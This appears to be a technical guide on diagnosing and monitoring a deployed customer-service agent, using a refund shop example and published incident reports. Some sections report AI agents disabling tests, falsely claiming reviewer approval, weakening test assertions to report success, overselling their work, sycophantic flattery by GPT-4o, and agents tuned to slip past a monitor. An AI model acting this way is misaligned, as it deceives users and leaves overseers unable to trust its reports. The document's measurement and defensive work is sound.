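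A low failure rate can also come from an agent that does very little. One alternative training method produced a model with a confirmed failure rate of 1.88%, slightly lower than V5's. The model achieved this by handing customers to human staff in its first reply, and it passed only 15.1% of simulated cases. Meituan therefore averages the pass rate with the share of cases without a confirmed failure. On this measure, V5 scored 96.07 and GPT-5.4 scored 96.10. A new version must score at least as well as the one it replaces, do well enough in a live comparison with GPT-5.4, and get a person's approval.

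In online satisfaction ratings, V0 was clearly behind GPT-5.4 (p = 0.03), while the small leads of V4 and V5 could be due to chance (p = 0.85 and p = 0.47). The in-house model had roughly caught up, though there were so few ratings that a real difference in either direction is possible. Satisfaction did not closely follow the offline failure rate. Between V0 and V1, confirmed failures fell by about a third, but the satisfaction gap with GPT-5.4 widened from 4.57 to 8.02 points.

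Jiang and colleagues publish no live failure rate for any version, so their online results don't show how often the agent broke its rules with real customers.

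## Telling a real change in live behaviour from a change in traffic or measurement

Suppose the shop's dashboard shows that the agent broke a rule in 6.0% of refund requests this month, up from 3.6% last month. The agent may have got worse, or something around it may have changed. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, lists the parts of a deployed system that can drift: users' prompts, the model, the retrieval system, the tools, user feedback and the refusal policy. The log and the grader can change too. The shop can save effort by checking the easiest causes first, starting with those that need only a query on its own records.

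### Checking the log and the grader

A small gap in the log can change the measured rate a lot. If nearly every request ends in a refund, losing the record of one identity check in 40 would raise the rate from 3.6% to 6.0%. The shop can look for such a gap by comparing its traces with the identity system's records and checking whether the rise began on the day of a logging software update.

Next, the shop can run its current grader on a saved sample of last month's traces. The traces haven't changed, so if the grader flags more of them than it did originally, the grader has changed. For a grader written in code, comparing version numbers is enough, but a judge model accessed through another company's API may change without notice.

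*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) builds this check into a monitor. People label a fixed set of items, called anchors, before monitoring starts, and the current judge re-scores them alongside the live traffic. Changes in the product can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels shifts, the judge must have changed. When the live scores set off an alarm, the monitor waits for a fixed number of items. If the anchors also set off an alarm by then, the monitor attributes the change to the judge.

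Li tested the monitor on streams of 1,200 items, drawn from one dataset of chatbot answers and one of summaries, with a change after item 300. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, which raised most average scores by between 0.02 and 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one re-scoring for every five live items, the monitor detected the new judge in all 60 runs on the answers and 50 of 60 on the summaries. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring for every 20 live items, it detected the new judge in only four of 60 runs on each dataset.

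A more lenient judge can't set off an alarm for falling quality, so a stricter judge is a better test of whether the monitor can tell a change in the judge from a change in the product. When Li gave the original judge a stricter scoring prompt, the monitor correctly attributed the alarm to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the answers if it waited up to 300 items, and in 91 if it waited 50. In half of these runs the product had also got worse. The monitor isn't designed to report both causes at once, so a team would still have to check the product after fixing the judge.

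Because the anchors are old outputs, stable anchor scores don't remove the need to revalidate the judge on each new version of the agent.

### Holding the traffic mix fixed

If the log and the grader are sound, the shop can check whether customers are asking for different things. Suppose the agent breaks a rule in 2% of simple requests, which involve one order and one payment, and in 10% of complex ones, which involve several orders or partial refunds. Last month 20% of requests were complex, and this month 50% are:

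- Last month: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%
- This month: 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6.0%

The overall rate has risen by two thirds, although the agent handles each kind of request as before. The shop can check this by taking this month's violation rate for each of the two kinds of request and weighting it by that kind's share of last month's requests. The result is 3.6%, so the whole rise came from the change in the mix of requests. Epidemiologists call this method *direct standardisation* and use it to compare death rates in populations with different age distributions.

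Usually both the mix of requests and the agent's behaviour change. If this month's rates were 3% for simple requests and 12% for complex ones, the overall rate would be 7.5%, up 3.9 points from last month. With last month's mix, it would be 4.8%, up only 1.2 points. Applying this month's mix to both months would give a rise of 1.5 points instead, so the shop should choose one mix and keep using it.

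A change in the mix of requests can also hide a decline. If the rates rose to the same 3% and 12%, but complex requests fell to 5% of traffic, the overall rate would be 3.45%. The dashboard would show a slight improvement even though the agent was doing worse on both kinds of request.

The shop should sort requests by what the customer asked for rather than by the length of the run. If it called every run with more than ten messages "complex", an agent that had started to confuse customers would produce more complex runs, and the shop would mistake the agent's failures for a change in traffic. The categories also have to be narrow, because the requests within a broad category such as "complex" may have become harder. A kind of request that nobody made last month has no share from that month to use as a weight.

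Separate rates also make local problems easier to detect. Li simulated a decline in one quality on one topic, such as less helpful answers to creative requests. A cheap judge scored every item, and a better judge scored a sample. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected a mild decline, even when the better judge scored 30% of the items, but one that tracked each topic separately detected it with the same number of scores.

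Even if the mix explains the rise, the agent is still failing 6.0% of this month's customers. The shop may want to send complex requests to its staff, but going back to an earlier version of the agent wouldn't help.

### Tools, policy text and the agent

If the rate is still higher with the mix held fixed, the shop can look for a fault in its tools or servers. It can split the violations by tool version, server, region and hour, and compare runs with and without a tool timeout. A fault in one payment server should affect only the runs that used it. Meituan's replays serve the same purpose for single cases by changing the model, policy or tools one at a time.

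A new policy can raise the violation rate by changing what counts as a violation. The shop can check this month's traces against last month's policy. If the rate returns to 3.6%, the agent's behaviour probably hasn't changed and the new policy is stricter. Someone may have forgotten to update the agent's prompt to match it.

The last possible cause is a change in the agent itself, meaning its model, its prompt or the software around them. A fixed suite helps here because it always uses the same requests, so changes in live traffic can't affect its score. Anthropic recommends running a regression suite continuously to catch drift. The shop can use the same grader for the suite and live traffic, then compare the two results.

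| Live rate, with the mix held fixed | Suite result | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Worse | The agent, or a tool that the suite shares with production |
| Higher | Unchanged | Live tools and servers, or situations that the suite doesn't contain |
| Unchanged | Worse | The test environment, or a weakness that customers seldom trigger |

If scores on the test suite have fallen, running the old and new versions of the agent on it side by side shows whether the new version caused the drop. If both now score worse than the old version used to, the cause is probably something they share, such as a tool or a model that its supplier has updated.

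An unchanged score may only mean that the suite is too small to detect a change. Agent B's suite of 100 tasks, with five attempts at each, had a standard error of 1.6 points from chance variation. The difference between two such results has a 95% margin of about 4.4 points, so a real fall of 2.4 points could easily go unnoticed. Reducing the margin to 2.4 points would take about 17 attempts at each task.

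### Setting an alarm

The shop can't carry out this diagnosis every morning, so it needs a rule for when to start. Xie describes an alarm as a threshold on a statistic that the monitor recalculates as each result arrives. A low threshold causes false alarms, and a high one delays detection of real changes.

Suppose the shop checks 1,000 runs a day and the usual violation rate is 3.6%, or 36 violations. An alarm set at 47 violations would go off by chance on about one ordinary day in 25, and an alarm set at 55 on fewer than one in 500.

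| | Alarm at 47 | Alarm at 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm in 30 ordinary days | 72% | 5% |
| Average wait if the rate rises to 4.6% | 2 days | 10 days |
| Average wait if the rate rises to 6.0% | 1 day | 1.3 days |

The 72% comes from looking 30 times. Each look has a small chance of a false alarm, and those chances add up. They add up faster if the shop watches 30 separate charts, one for each combination of three rules and ten kinds of request.

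Checking after every run is even worse. Li applied an ordinary significance test at the 5% level each time a new anchor score arrived, which he describes as standard industry practice. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. In 16 of the 60 streams with a change, it raised an alarm before the change had happened.

*Sequential tests* allow continuous checking. The shop could keep a score that compares two explanations, a violation rate of 6.0% and the usual 3.6%. The score starts at 1 and is updated after every run. A violation multiplies it by 6.0/3.6, or 1.67, and a run without one multiplies it by 94.0/96.4, or 0.975. The shop would raise an alarm if the score reached 20.

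While the true rate is 3.6%, the score behaves like the money of a gambler making fair bets. Each bet leaves the gambler with the same amount on average, so someone who starts with $1 has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, no matter how often or how long the shop checks. If the true rate is 6.0% from the start, the score takes roughly 450 runs on average to reach 20.

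This is a version of the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses Wald's test for offline regression testing so that testers can stop as soon as they have enough evidence, since one run of an agent can cost up to a dollar.

In the simple version, the score keeps shrinking while the agent behaves normally. After a quiet month, it would be so close to zero that a new problem would take a very long time to raise it to 20. E. S. Page's 1954 method solves this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. With this method, the shop gives up the 5% limit and instead controls the average time between false alarms. With a threshold of 30,000, that average is at least 30,000 runs, or a month of the shop's checks, and the test would detect a rise to 6.0% after about 1,500 runs.

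The shop also has to choose what size of change to detect. A test designed for a rise to 6.0% could take a long time to detect a rise to 4.6%. Li's monitor avoids this choice by adjusting the size of its bets to the data so far. It raised false alarms in only 3% of unchanged streams.

Some outcomes take days to appear, and no test can remove that delay. Suppose 2% of refund requests lead to a reopened ticket within seven days, and half of those tickets reopen within two days. A chart of tickets reopened so far would show 2% for last week's requests and 1% for requests from two days ago, even if the service had not changed. The shop can instead compare the share of tickets reopened within two days of the request this week with the same share last week. This gives an early warning, but a problem that customers notice only when their bank statement arrives would still take longer to appear.

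### Trying a new version on live traffic

A difference between this month and last month can always have other explanations, because traffic, tools and policies may all have changed. When the shop has a new version of its agent, it can rule out many of these explanations by running the old and new versions at the same time.

With *shadow traffic*, the new version receives copies of live requests, but customers see only the old version's replies. As with replaying old conversations, the shop has to block the new version from issuing real refunds, and the comparison is reliable only for the next step.

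In a *gradual release*, the shop gives the new version to a small share of customers and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. In a *randomised A/B test*, the shop assigns each customer a version at random. The two groups then send roughly the same mix of requests in the same week, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, the shop can attribute the difference to the version.

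| Design | What customers are exposed to | What the shop can attribute to the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow traffic | Nothing new, if the copy can't take real actions | A different reply or tool call on the same kind of request, but not customers' reactions |
| Gradual release | The new version, for a small but growing group | Large faults, and smaller differences only if the group is random and the shop compares it with customers on the old version |
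| Randomised A/B test | The new version, for the whole test group until the test ends | The average effect on every signal that the shop records |

A cautious release can take days to reveal a change in behaviour. If 1% of the shop's 10,000 daily requests go to the new version, it handles 100 a day. Detecting a rise in violations from 3.6% to 6.0% with 80% probability takes about 550 requests, or nearly six days. Sending 10% of traffic to the new version cuts this to less than a day, but exposes ten times as many customers to it each day.

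The shop can also leave a few randomly chosen customers on the old version after the release. If the violation rate rises for them too, the new version is probably not the cause.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PEAR*, arrange such tests in a sequence for an online shopping company's search system. AI agents propose changes to how the system ranks results, and each change has to pass up to four stages:

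1. Replay of past requests, where a model estimates how many orders the new ranking would produce.
2. Shadow traffic, scored by the same model.
3. A randomised test on a small group of users, lasting hours.
4. A larger randomised test, lasting days.

At every stage, a change advances if the whole 95% confidence interval for its effect is above zero, stops if the whole interval is below zero, and otherwise stays where it is for more testing. A person has to approve each change before any user sees it.

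The reported experiments began with shadow traffic because restrictions on data access ruled out the replay stage. Across three tasks, 13 candidates advanced from 454 test groups. About 11 would have advanced by chance if no change had any effect and each group had one independent test, and retesting the undecided ones would have added more. The later stages therefore did much of the filtering. In one task, none of the six candidates from the first two rounds of searching showed a significant gain in the final stage.

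The effects also shrank as the tests became more realistic:

| Change | Shadow traffic: predicted orders | Short live test: orders | Long live test: orders per daily user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +45.88% | +15.48% | +2.73% |
| B | +61.64% | +29.76% | +2.16% |

The three columns measure different things, so the sizes are not directly comparable. Some shrinkage is expected anyway, because when a change stands out among many noisy results, part of its measured size is usually due to chance. Change B was ahead in the first two stages and behind in the last, so a company that stopped before the last stage might have chosen the wrong change.

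*PEAR* covers one search system, where each request produces a single ranked list. An agent can go wrong several turns into a conversation, and its mistakes may include sending money. The shop could use the same order of stages, but it would need to measure violation rates as well as sales, and it would need a rule for stopping a test as soon as the new version pays the wrong person.

### Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025

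Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes a decline in quality caused by infrastructure bugs. Beginning on 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic then made the error more common, and in the worst hour of 31 August the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Two more bugs appeared on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could remove the most probable next word from the model's choices.

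Anthropic had benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers and releases to small groups. The evaluations did not show the decline users described, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. One bug was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

The online signal was user complaints about worse answers, which began in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's traffic change. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August because the complaints continued and grew more frequent. It did not add Opus 3 to the affected models on its public incident page,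 *Model output quality* (2025), until 12 September.

An overall rate would have been a poor way to detect the first bug. Suppose a similar fault sent 0.8% of the shop's requests to a bad server, where the agent broke a rule 20% of the time instead of 3.6%. The overall rate would rise by only 0.13 points, far too little to set off either of the shop's alarms. Measuring the rate separately for each server would make the fault much easier to find. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on its production systems.

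### Complaints about Claude Code in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints about its coding agent to three changes. This time the faults were in the software and settings around the model, not in the model itself or the servers.

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, to reduce long delays.
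- On 26 March, it released a change to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so the agent forgot why it had done things.
- On 16 April, it added a prompt instruction that limited the length of the agent's messages.

The offline evidence differed for each change. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April. The deletion bug went unnoticed in code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to how the product displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. The length limit passed several weeks of testing. One evaluation showed a 3% drop only later, when Anthropic removed lines from the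 prompt one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations.

Online, users said the agent was forgetful and repetitive, and some reported using up their allowance faster than expected. Anthropic believes the deletion bug also caused the faster usage, because the system repeatedly had to reprocess text it would otherwise have stored. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

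As in 2025, the early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation. The three changes affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic says that users who sent specific, reproducible examples helped it find the causes. The shop could make the same kind of search easier by recording each run's effort setting, prompt version and time since the last message, then comparing violation rates across these values.

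Complaints don't always lead to one clear fault. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo and the Codex Team (2025) describe OpenAI's investigation of reports that its coding agent Codex had got worse. They found no single large problem that would explain a steady decline, and attributed the reports to several smaller faults and to shifts in behaviour over time, some of them encouraged by new features.

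### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

Anthropic's tests failed to reproduce what users noticed. In April 2025, OpenAI's live test instead gave a positive result for a harmful update to GPT-4o. The update made ChatGPT *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small A/B test seemed to show that users liked the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's written principles discouraged sycophancy and staff had discussed the risk, but the release process had no evaluation for it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

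A larger A/B test would probably have produced the same result with more confidence. The test measured ratings, preferences and usage, and people may well prefer an assistant that agrees with them. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, so similar feedback helped both to shape the model and to approve it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

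The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI watched early usage, user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about a day. It then began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process, and committed to blocking launches over behaviour concerns even when the A/B results look good.

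## Moving checks and failures between the suite and the monitor

OpenAI turned a failure in live use into an offline test when it added sycophancy evaluations to its release process. Checks can also move from a suite to a monitor. The best signal for a behaviour often differs between the two settings, because many offline signals depend on facts that aren't available in live traffic.

| Behaviour | Best offline signal | Best online signal | What neither shows |
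|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final state | The database matches the state the tester expected | Payment records, then disputes and reopened tickets | Whether an undisputed refund went to someone who deserved it |
| Required order of steps | A code assertion, on tasks that tempt the agent to skip a step | The same assertion on every trace | Steps that nobody recorded |
| Truthful report of actions | The agent's message after the tester makes a tool fail | The agent's message compared with the last tool result before it | How the customer understood the message |
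| Tone | A judge's rubric, checked against human ratings | The same rubric on a random sample of conversations | How a customer who said nothing felt |
| Unproductive looping | Tool calls beyond those in the reference solution | Repeated calls whose results don't change | Whether an extra call would have caught an error on another day |
| User satisfaction | Simulated customers, as a rough guide to which version is better | A survey of randomly chosen customers | The opinions of people who don't reply |
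| Rare severe harm | Tasks designed to provoke it | An alert on every run that breaks a strict rule, plus incident reports | Kinds of harm that nobody has thought of or reported |

The order of steps is the easiest behaviour to check in both the test suite and the monitor, because the same code can read a test trace and a live one. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes using traces to monitor deployed agents and to run automated tests after each change to the software.

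Loops are easier to detect in the suite because it has a reference solution to compare against. If a refund needs five tool calls and the agent made 20, most of them were probably unnecessary. Live requests have no reference solution, so the monitor has to detect loops by looking for repeated calls.

A tone check can move to live traffic fairly easily because it doesn't need a known correct answer to compare against. Anthropic's sketch of a refund test uses a judge to decide whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. Anthropic suggests using a separate judge for each quality, which should help keep a warm tone from raising the accuracy score.

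### Turning an offline check into a monitor

Suppose the shop's suite contains a task in which the payment tool always returns an error. The grader fails the run if the agent says that the refund is complete, because the tester knows that the test database contains no refund. Using this check on live traffic takes four steps:

1. Remove the check's dependence on a known right answer, or replace that answer with an outcome that arrives later.
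2. Estimate how many false alarms the check will raise at the live base rate.
3. Fix the population of runs that the check counts.
4. Name the person who acts on an alert.

In production, the refund tool's last result before the message can replace the test database. A judge interprets the message and code reads the tool result, as before. The shop's payment records provide a second check a few days later.

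These two checks can give different results. If the tool reports success and the bank later rejects the payment, the customer received false information, but the agent only passed on the tool's report, so the shop should count this as a payment fault. If the tool reports an error and the agent announces a refund anyway, the agent has broken the honest-reporting rule, even if a staff member pays the customer that afternoon.

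To estimate false alarms, suppose the agent handles 10,000 runs a day. In 600 of them, a refund has failed or is still pending, and in 90 of those the agent says the refund is complete. The judge catches 90% of the false messages and wrongly flags 3% of the other runs. Staff need five minutes to check each alert.

| Runs that the judge reads | Correct alerts | False alarms | Staff time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
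| All 10,000 | 81 | 297 | 31.5 hours |
| Only the 600 with a failed or pending refund | 81 | 15 | 8 hours |

Using code to select the runs removes 95% of the false alarms without missing any more of the 90 false messages, and it reduces the work from about four people to one. However, the judge may make more mistakes on the 600 runs than on ordinary ones, because the 600 contain ambiguous messages such as "your refund is on its way". The shop should have people label a sample of these runs before it relies on the 3% figure.

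The 600 runs cover only failed and pending refunds, so they also leave out any violation in which the agent announces a refund without having called the refund tool. The shop could add every run in which the customer asked for a refund and the agent made no refund call. That would change the denominator, so the shop should start a new chart instead of continuing the old one.

One weakness of production monitoring, according to Anthropic, is that problems reach users before the company knows about them. By the time this monitor raises an alert, the customer has read the message. The shop could assign the support worker on duty to send her a correction that day, and an engineer to find the cause if alerts become more frequent.

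The agent should not be able to change the records the monitor uses. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used language model judges to look for misbehaviour in real coding sessions. In 1.9% of 4,990 sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset, a judge found severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without permission. Some agents disabled tests, and others falsely claimed a reviewer had approved their work.

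### Turning a live failure into a test

The shop's new monitor raised an alert. A customer had asked for a $60 refund for a broken lamp. The refund tool returned "pending", but the agent told her, "Your refund is complete." The next day the bank rejected the payment because her card had expired. The suite had no task like this because its broken payment tool always returned an error, never "pending".

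The shop can turn this failure into a test in six steps:

1. Remove personal data, but keep the details on which the rule depends.
2. Save the policy then in force, along with the versions of the model, prompt and tools.
3. Reproduce the failure.
4. Write down the expected behaviour.
5. Add a contrasting case.
6. Keep the test out of training data.

The shop can replace the customer's name and order number with invented ones, but it has to keep the "pending" result and the sequence of events. It also needs the policy saved from that day to decide whether the agent did anything wrong. If that policy told the agent to describe pending refunds as complete, the shop should correct the policy.

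*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool for the first and third steps. The tool records the input and output of each model call, tool call and routing decision, and removes sensitive values before saving anything. A developer can later replay the run, taking some steps from the record and running others with new code.

In one of the six incidents, an agent's refund tool confused the order number with the amount to pay. The test replayed the model's original request and ran the refund tool live. The test failed with the old tool and passed once the tool had a limit on refunds. A simpler test that replayed every step from the record failed both times, because it never ran the repaired tool.

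The method gave the expected results on all six incidents. But Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together and used simulated models, so they have not shown how often the method would reproduce failures of a real agent.

Reproducing the lamp failure is harder because the fault is in what the model wrote. The shop would take the tool results from the record and have the model rewrite the final message, perhaps 50 times. If the agent makes this mistake in one of every 200 such situations, there is a 78% chance that all 50 messages will be correct. The shop should therefore keep the case even if it can't reproduce the failure.

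The shop can also search its logs for more examples. Husain and Shankar recommend looking for signals that accompany a rare failure, such as a particular sequence of tool calls. In this case, the shop would look for runs in which a "pending" result came just before a message to the customer.

The expected behaviour might read: "The agent says that the refund is pending and does not say that it is complete." A person should write or approve this sentence, because a model that writes a test from a faulty run may treat the fault as correct. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) measured this problem in ordinary software. Its researchers inserted 60,780 faults into 145 past code changes and had language models write tests for the faulty code. The tests accepted between 8.4% and 16.9% of the faults as expected behaviour, more than they revealed.

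For the contrasting case, the shop can change only the tool's result, to "processed". The agent should then say that the refund has gone through. Without this case, an agent that never confirmed any refund would pass.

Chawla and Koul's results also show how little a single recording covers. They made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, and their tests detected 51. No test built from the same recordings could have detected another 110, because those changes did not affect how the tools handled the recorded input. The remaining 31 changed details that the tests deliberately ignored, and the tools still blocked the unsafe action.

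*ProbeAgent* (2026) offers a way to find related cases by proposing explanations for an agent's failure and building new tests from them. In the lamp failure, the agent may treat "pending" as success, or it may ignore the tool's result entirely. A task in which the tool returns "failed" would help distinguish these explanations, since only the second predicts a false message.

Finally, the shop has to keep the test away from anyone who trains the model, as Meituan does by separating its training cases from its evaluation cases. If the shop wants to train the agent on pending refunds, it should use different conversations. Commey suggests checking whether a model can recite test cases word for word, which would suggest that it saw them in training.

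### A prompt change with opposite effects

The shop might try to prevent more false messages by adding general rules to the agent's prompt. An experiment by Commey suggests that the shop should then rerun the whole suite, including tests unrelated to refunds.

Commey tested two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on three suites of 30 cases. One suite asked for data in raw JSON, a format that other software can read. Another asked for answers based on supplied sources, with citations, and the third tested whether the model followed instructions about matters such as length and format. Each model attempted every case once under each of five prompts. Qwen passed the following numbers of cases:

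| Prompt | JSON | Sources | Instructions | Total of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 | 26 | 20 | 50 |
| Baseline plus a short reminder to follow instructions | 4 | 24 | 20 | 48 |
| Baseline plus generic rules | 22 | 9 | 17 | 48 |
| Baseline plus a full new system prompt | 30 | 16 | 19 | 65 |
| Baseline plus guidance written not to conflict with the task | 25 | 21 | 23 | 69 |

The generic rules greatly improved Qwen's JSON output but badly hurt its answers from sources. The overall score fell by only two, so a team watching only that score would have missed both changes. The fall on sources, from 87% to 30%, is too large to be due to the choice of cases alone. The JSON gain is less impressive than it looks, because the baseline mostly failed by adding formatting or explanations around the data.

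Llama 3 responded differently to the same generic rules. It went from 19 to 22 on the sources suite, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The shop therefore can't assume a prompt change that worked with one model will work with the next.

Several of these checks can also run on live traffic, because code can test whether a response is valid JSON or contains a citation without knowing the right answer. The sources suite also checked for expected words in the answer, and that check has to stay offline unless someone supplies the words for each live question.

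Whether the generic rules would improve the live service depends on what users ask for. If 90% of requests needed answers from sources, 10% needed JSON, and Qwen performed as it did in the suites, the rules would cut the overall pass rate from 79% to 34%. If the proportions were reversed, they would raise it from 21% to 69%. Commey cautions that the suites are too small to estimate reliability in production, so these figures only illustrate the effect of the mix of requests.

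### Rates that count different things

As the shop adds live failures to its suite, the suite score becomes a worse estimate of the agent's live success rate. Suppose the agent passes 190 of 200 tasks, or 95%. The shop adds 20 tasks based on recent failures, and the agent fails them all. The score drops to 86%, although the agent hasn't changed. Engineers then fix 15 of the 20 failures, which raises the score to 93%, still below the original 95% even though the agent has improved.

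Running both versions of the agent on the same 220 tasks would show the improvement, but the suite score can't be used to estimate how often customers encounter failures. The mix of failures in the suite doesn't show how common each kind is either, because it depends on how the shop found them. Anthropic notes that user feedback skews towards severe problems, and a customer who never checks her bank statement won't report a message that falsely says she was refunded.

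Live rates can also be hard to compare with each other. Zhang measured how often coding agents severely oversold their success, for example by claiming to have converted a set of tests after deleting one they couldn't convert. The rate was 1.8% in the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% in the coding sessions of Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. The same judge assessed both sets, so the gap may reflect differences in users, tasks, models or instructions.

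The study's summary gives a rate of "around 2%" for 8,600 sessions, but that is the rate in SWE-chat alone. Combining the two sources would give about 1%. Zhang also warns against comparing the models in the study, because each handled a different, non-random set of sessions.

### Tuning the agent to its monitor

A monitor becomes less informative if the shop uses its alerts to adjust the agent. If engineers keep changing the prompt until alerts become rare, the agent may start writing "You're all set!" instead of "Your refund is complete", which misleads customers just as much but is harder for the judge to recognise. If the judge then catches 30% of false messages instead of 90%, correct alerts fall from 81 to 27 a day, while the agent still sends 90 false messages a day.

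Commey describes the same danger with rubrics. If a rubric rewards citations, a system may add fake ones. Suites have a similar problem when developers repeatedly adjust an agent to pass a fixed set of tests. Commey recommends keeping some cases that nobody uses to make decisions, and checking whether the agent still passes when the wording changes.

The alerts are still useful for improving the agent because they come from real failures, which customers would keep experiencing if the shop ignored them. The shop can use them as long as it judges the result with a check that wasn't used to make the changes. For example, people could read a random sample of messages about pending refunds each month, without showing their individual verdicts to the engineers who adjust the prompt.

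### Keeping the suite up to date

A test can become wrong without anyone editing it. When the shop lowered its approval limit from $150 to $100, any task that required the agent to pay $120 without approval began to reward a violation. An agent that followed the new policy would fail, and a developer might try to fix the failure by telling the agent to ignore the new limit.

The shop can label each task with the policy rules it depends on, so that when a rule changes, someone can find the affected tasks and update or retire them. Anthropic advises giving every suite a clear owner. In its experience, it worked best to have a dedicated team handle the infrastructure while product teams and subject experts wrote most of the tasks.

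A language model given this maintenance may weaken a test to make it pass. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) studied a system of AI agents that repaired tests for a user interface. The system reported success on one group of tests after replacing an assertion that required a specific value with one that accepted almost any value that wasn't empty, zero or false. In the shop's suite, a similar repair might replace "says that the refund is pending" with "mentions the refund", and the original false message would pass. A person should approve any change to the expected behaviour.

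### What a report should state

If the shop announces that its agent gives false refund information in 0.9% of runs, an outsider can't judge that figure without knowing how the shop produced it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't usually make structured, standardised claims about safety that others can clearly verify or refute. Outsiders also struggle to tell whether training has only taught a model to do well on alignment benchmarks.

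Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged Anthropic's monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggested, after reading examples that the public version left out. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review for the research group METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but it made no redactions.

For its refund monitor, the shop could publish the following details with each weekly rate:

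| Item | What the shop would state |
|---|---|
| Versions | The versions of the agent's model, prompt and tools, the policy in force, and the judge's model and rubric |
| Population | 70,000 completed runs, including 4,200 with a failed or pending refund |
| Sampling | How many flagged and unflagged runs people reviewed, how the shop chose them, and how it weighted the results |
| Grader error | The judge caught 54 of 60 known violations and wrongly flagged 6 of 200 good runs |
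| Exclusions | 900 further runs without logs, and 45 reviewed runs on which the reviewers reached no verdict |

The counts for grader error are more useful than the percentages alone because an outsider can use them to work out how uncertain the judge's sensitivity is and how much that affects the published rate. The judge caught 90% of the known violations, but there were only 60 of them, so its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 95%.

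Stating the number of unlogged runs lets readers calculate how much those runs could change the result. If the agent gave false refund information in 10% of the 900 unlogged runs, the overall rate would rise from 0.9% to just over 1.0%.
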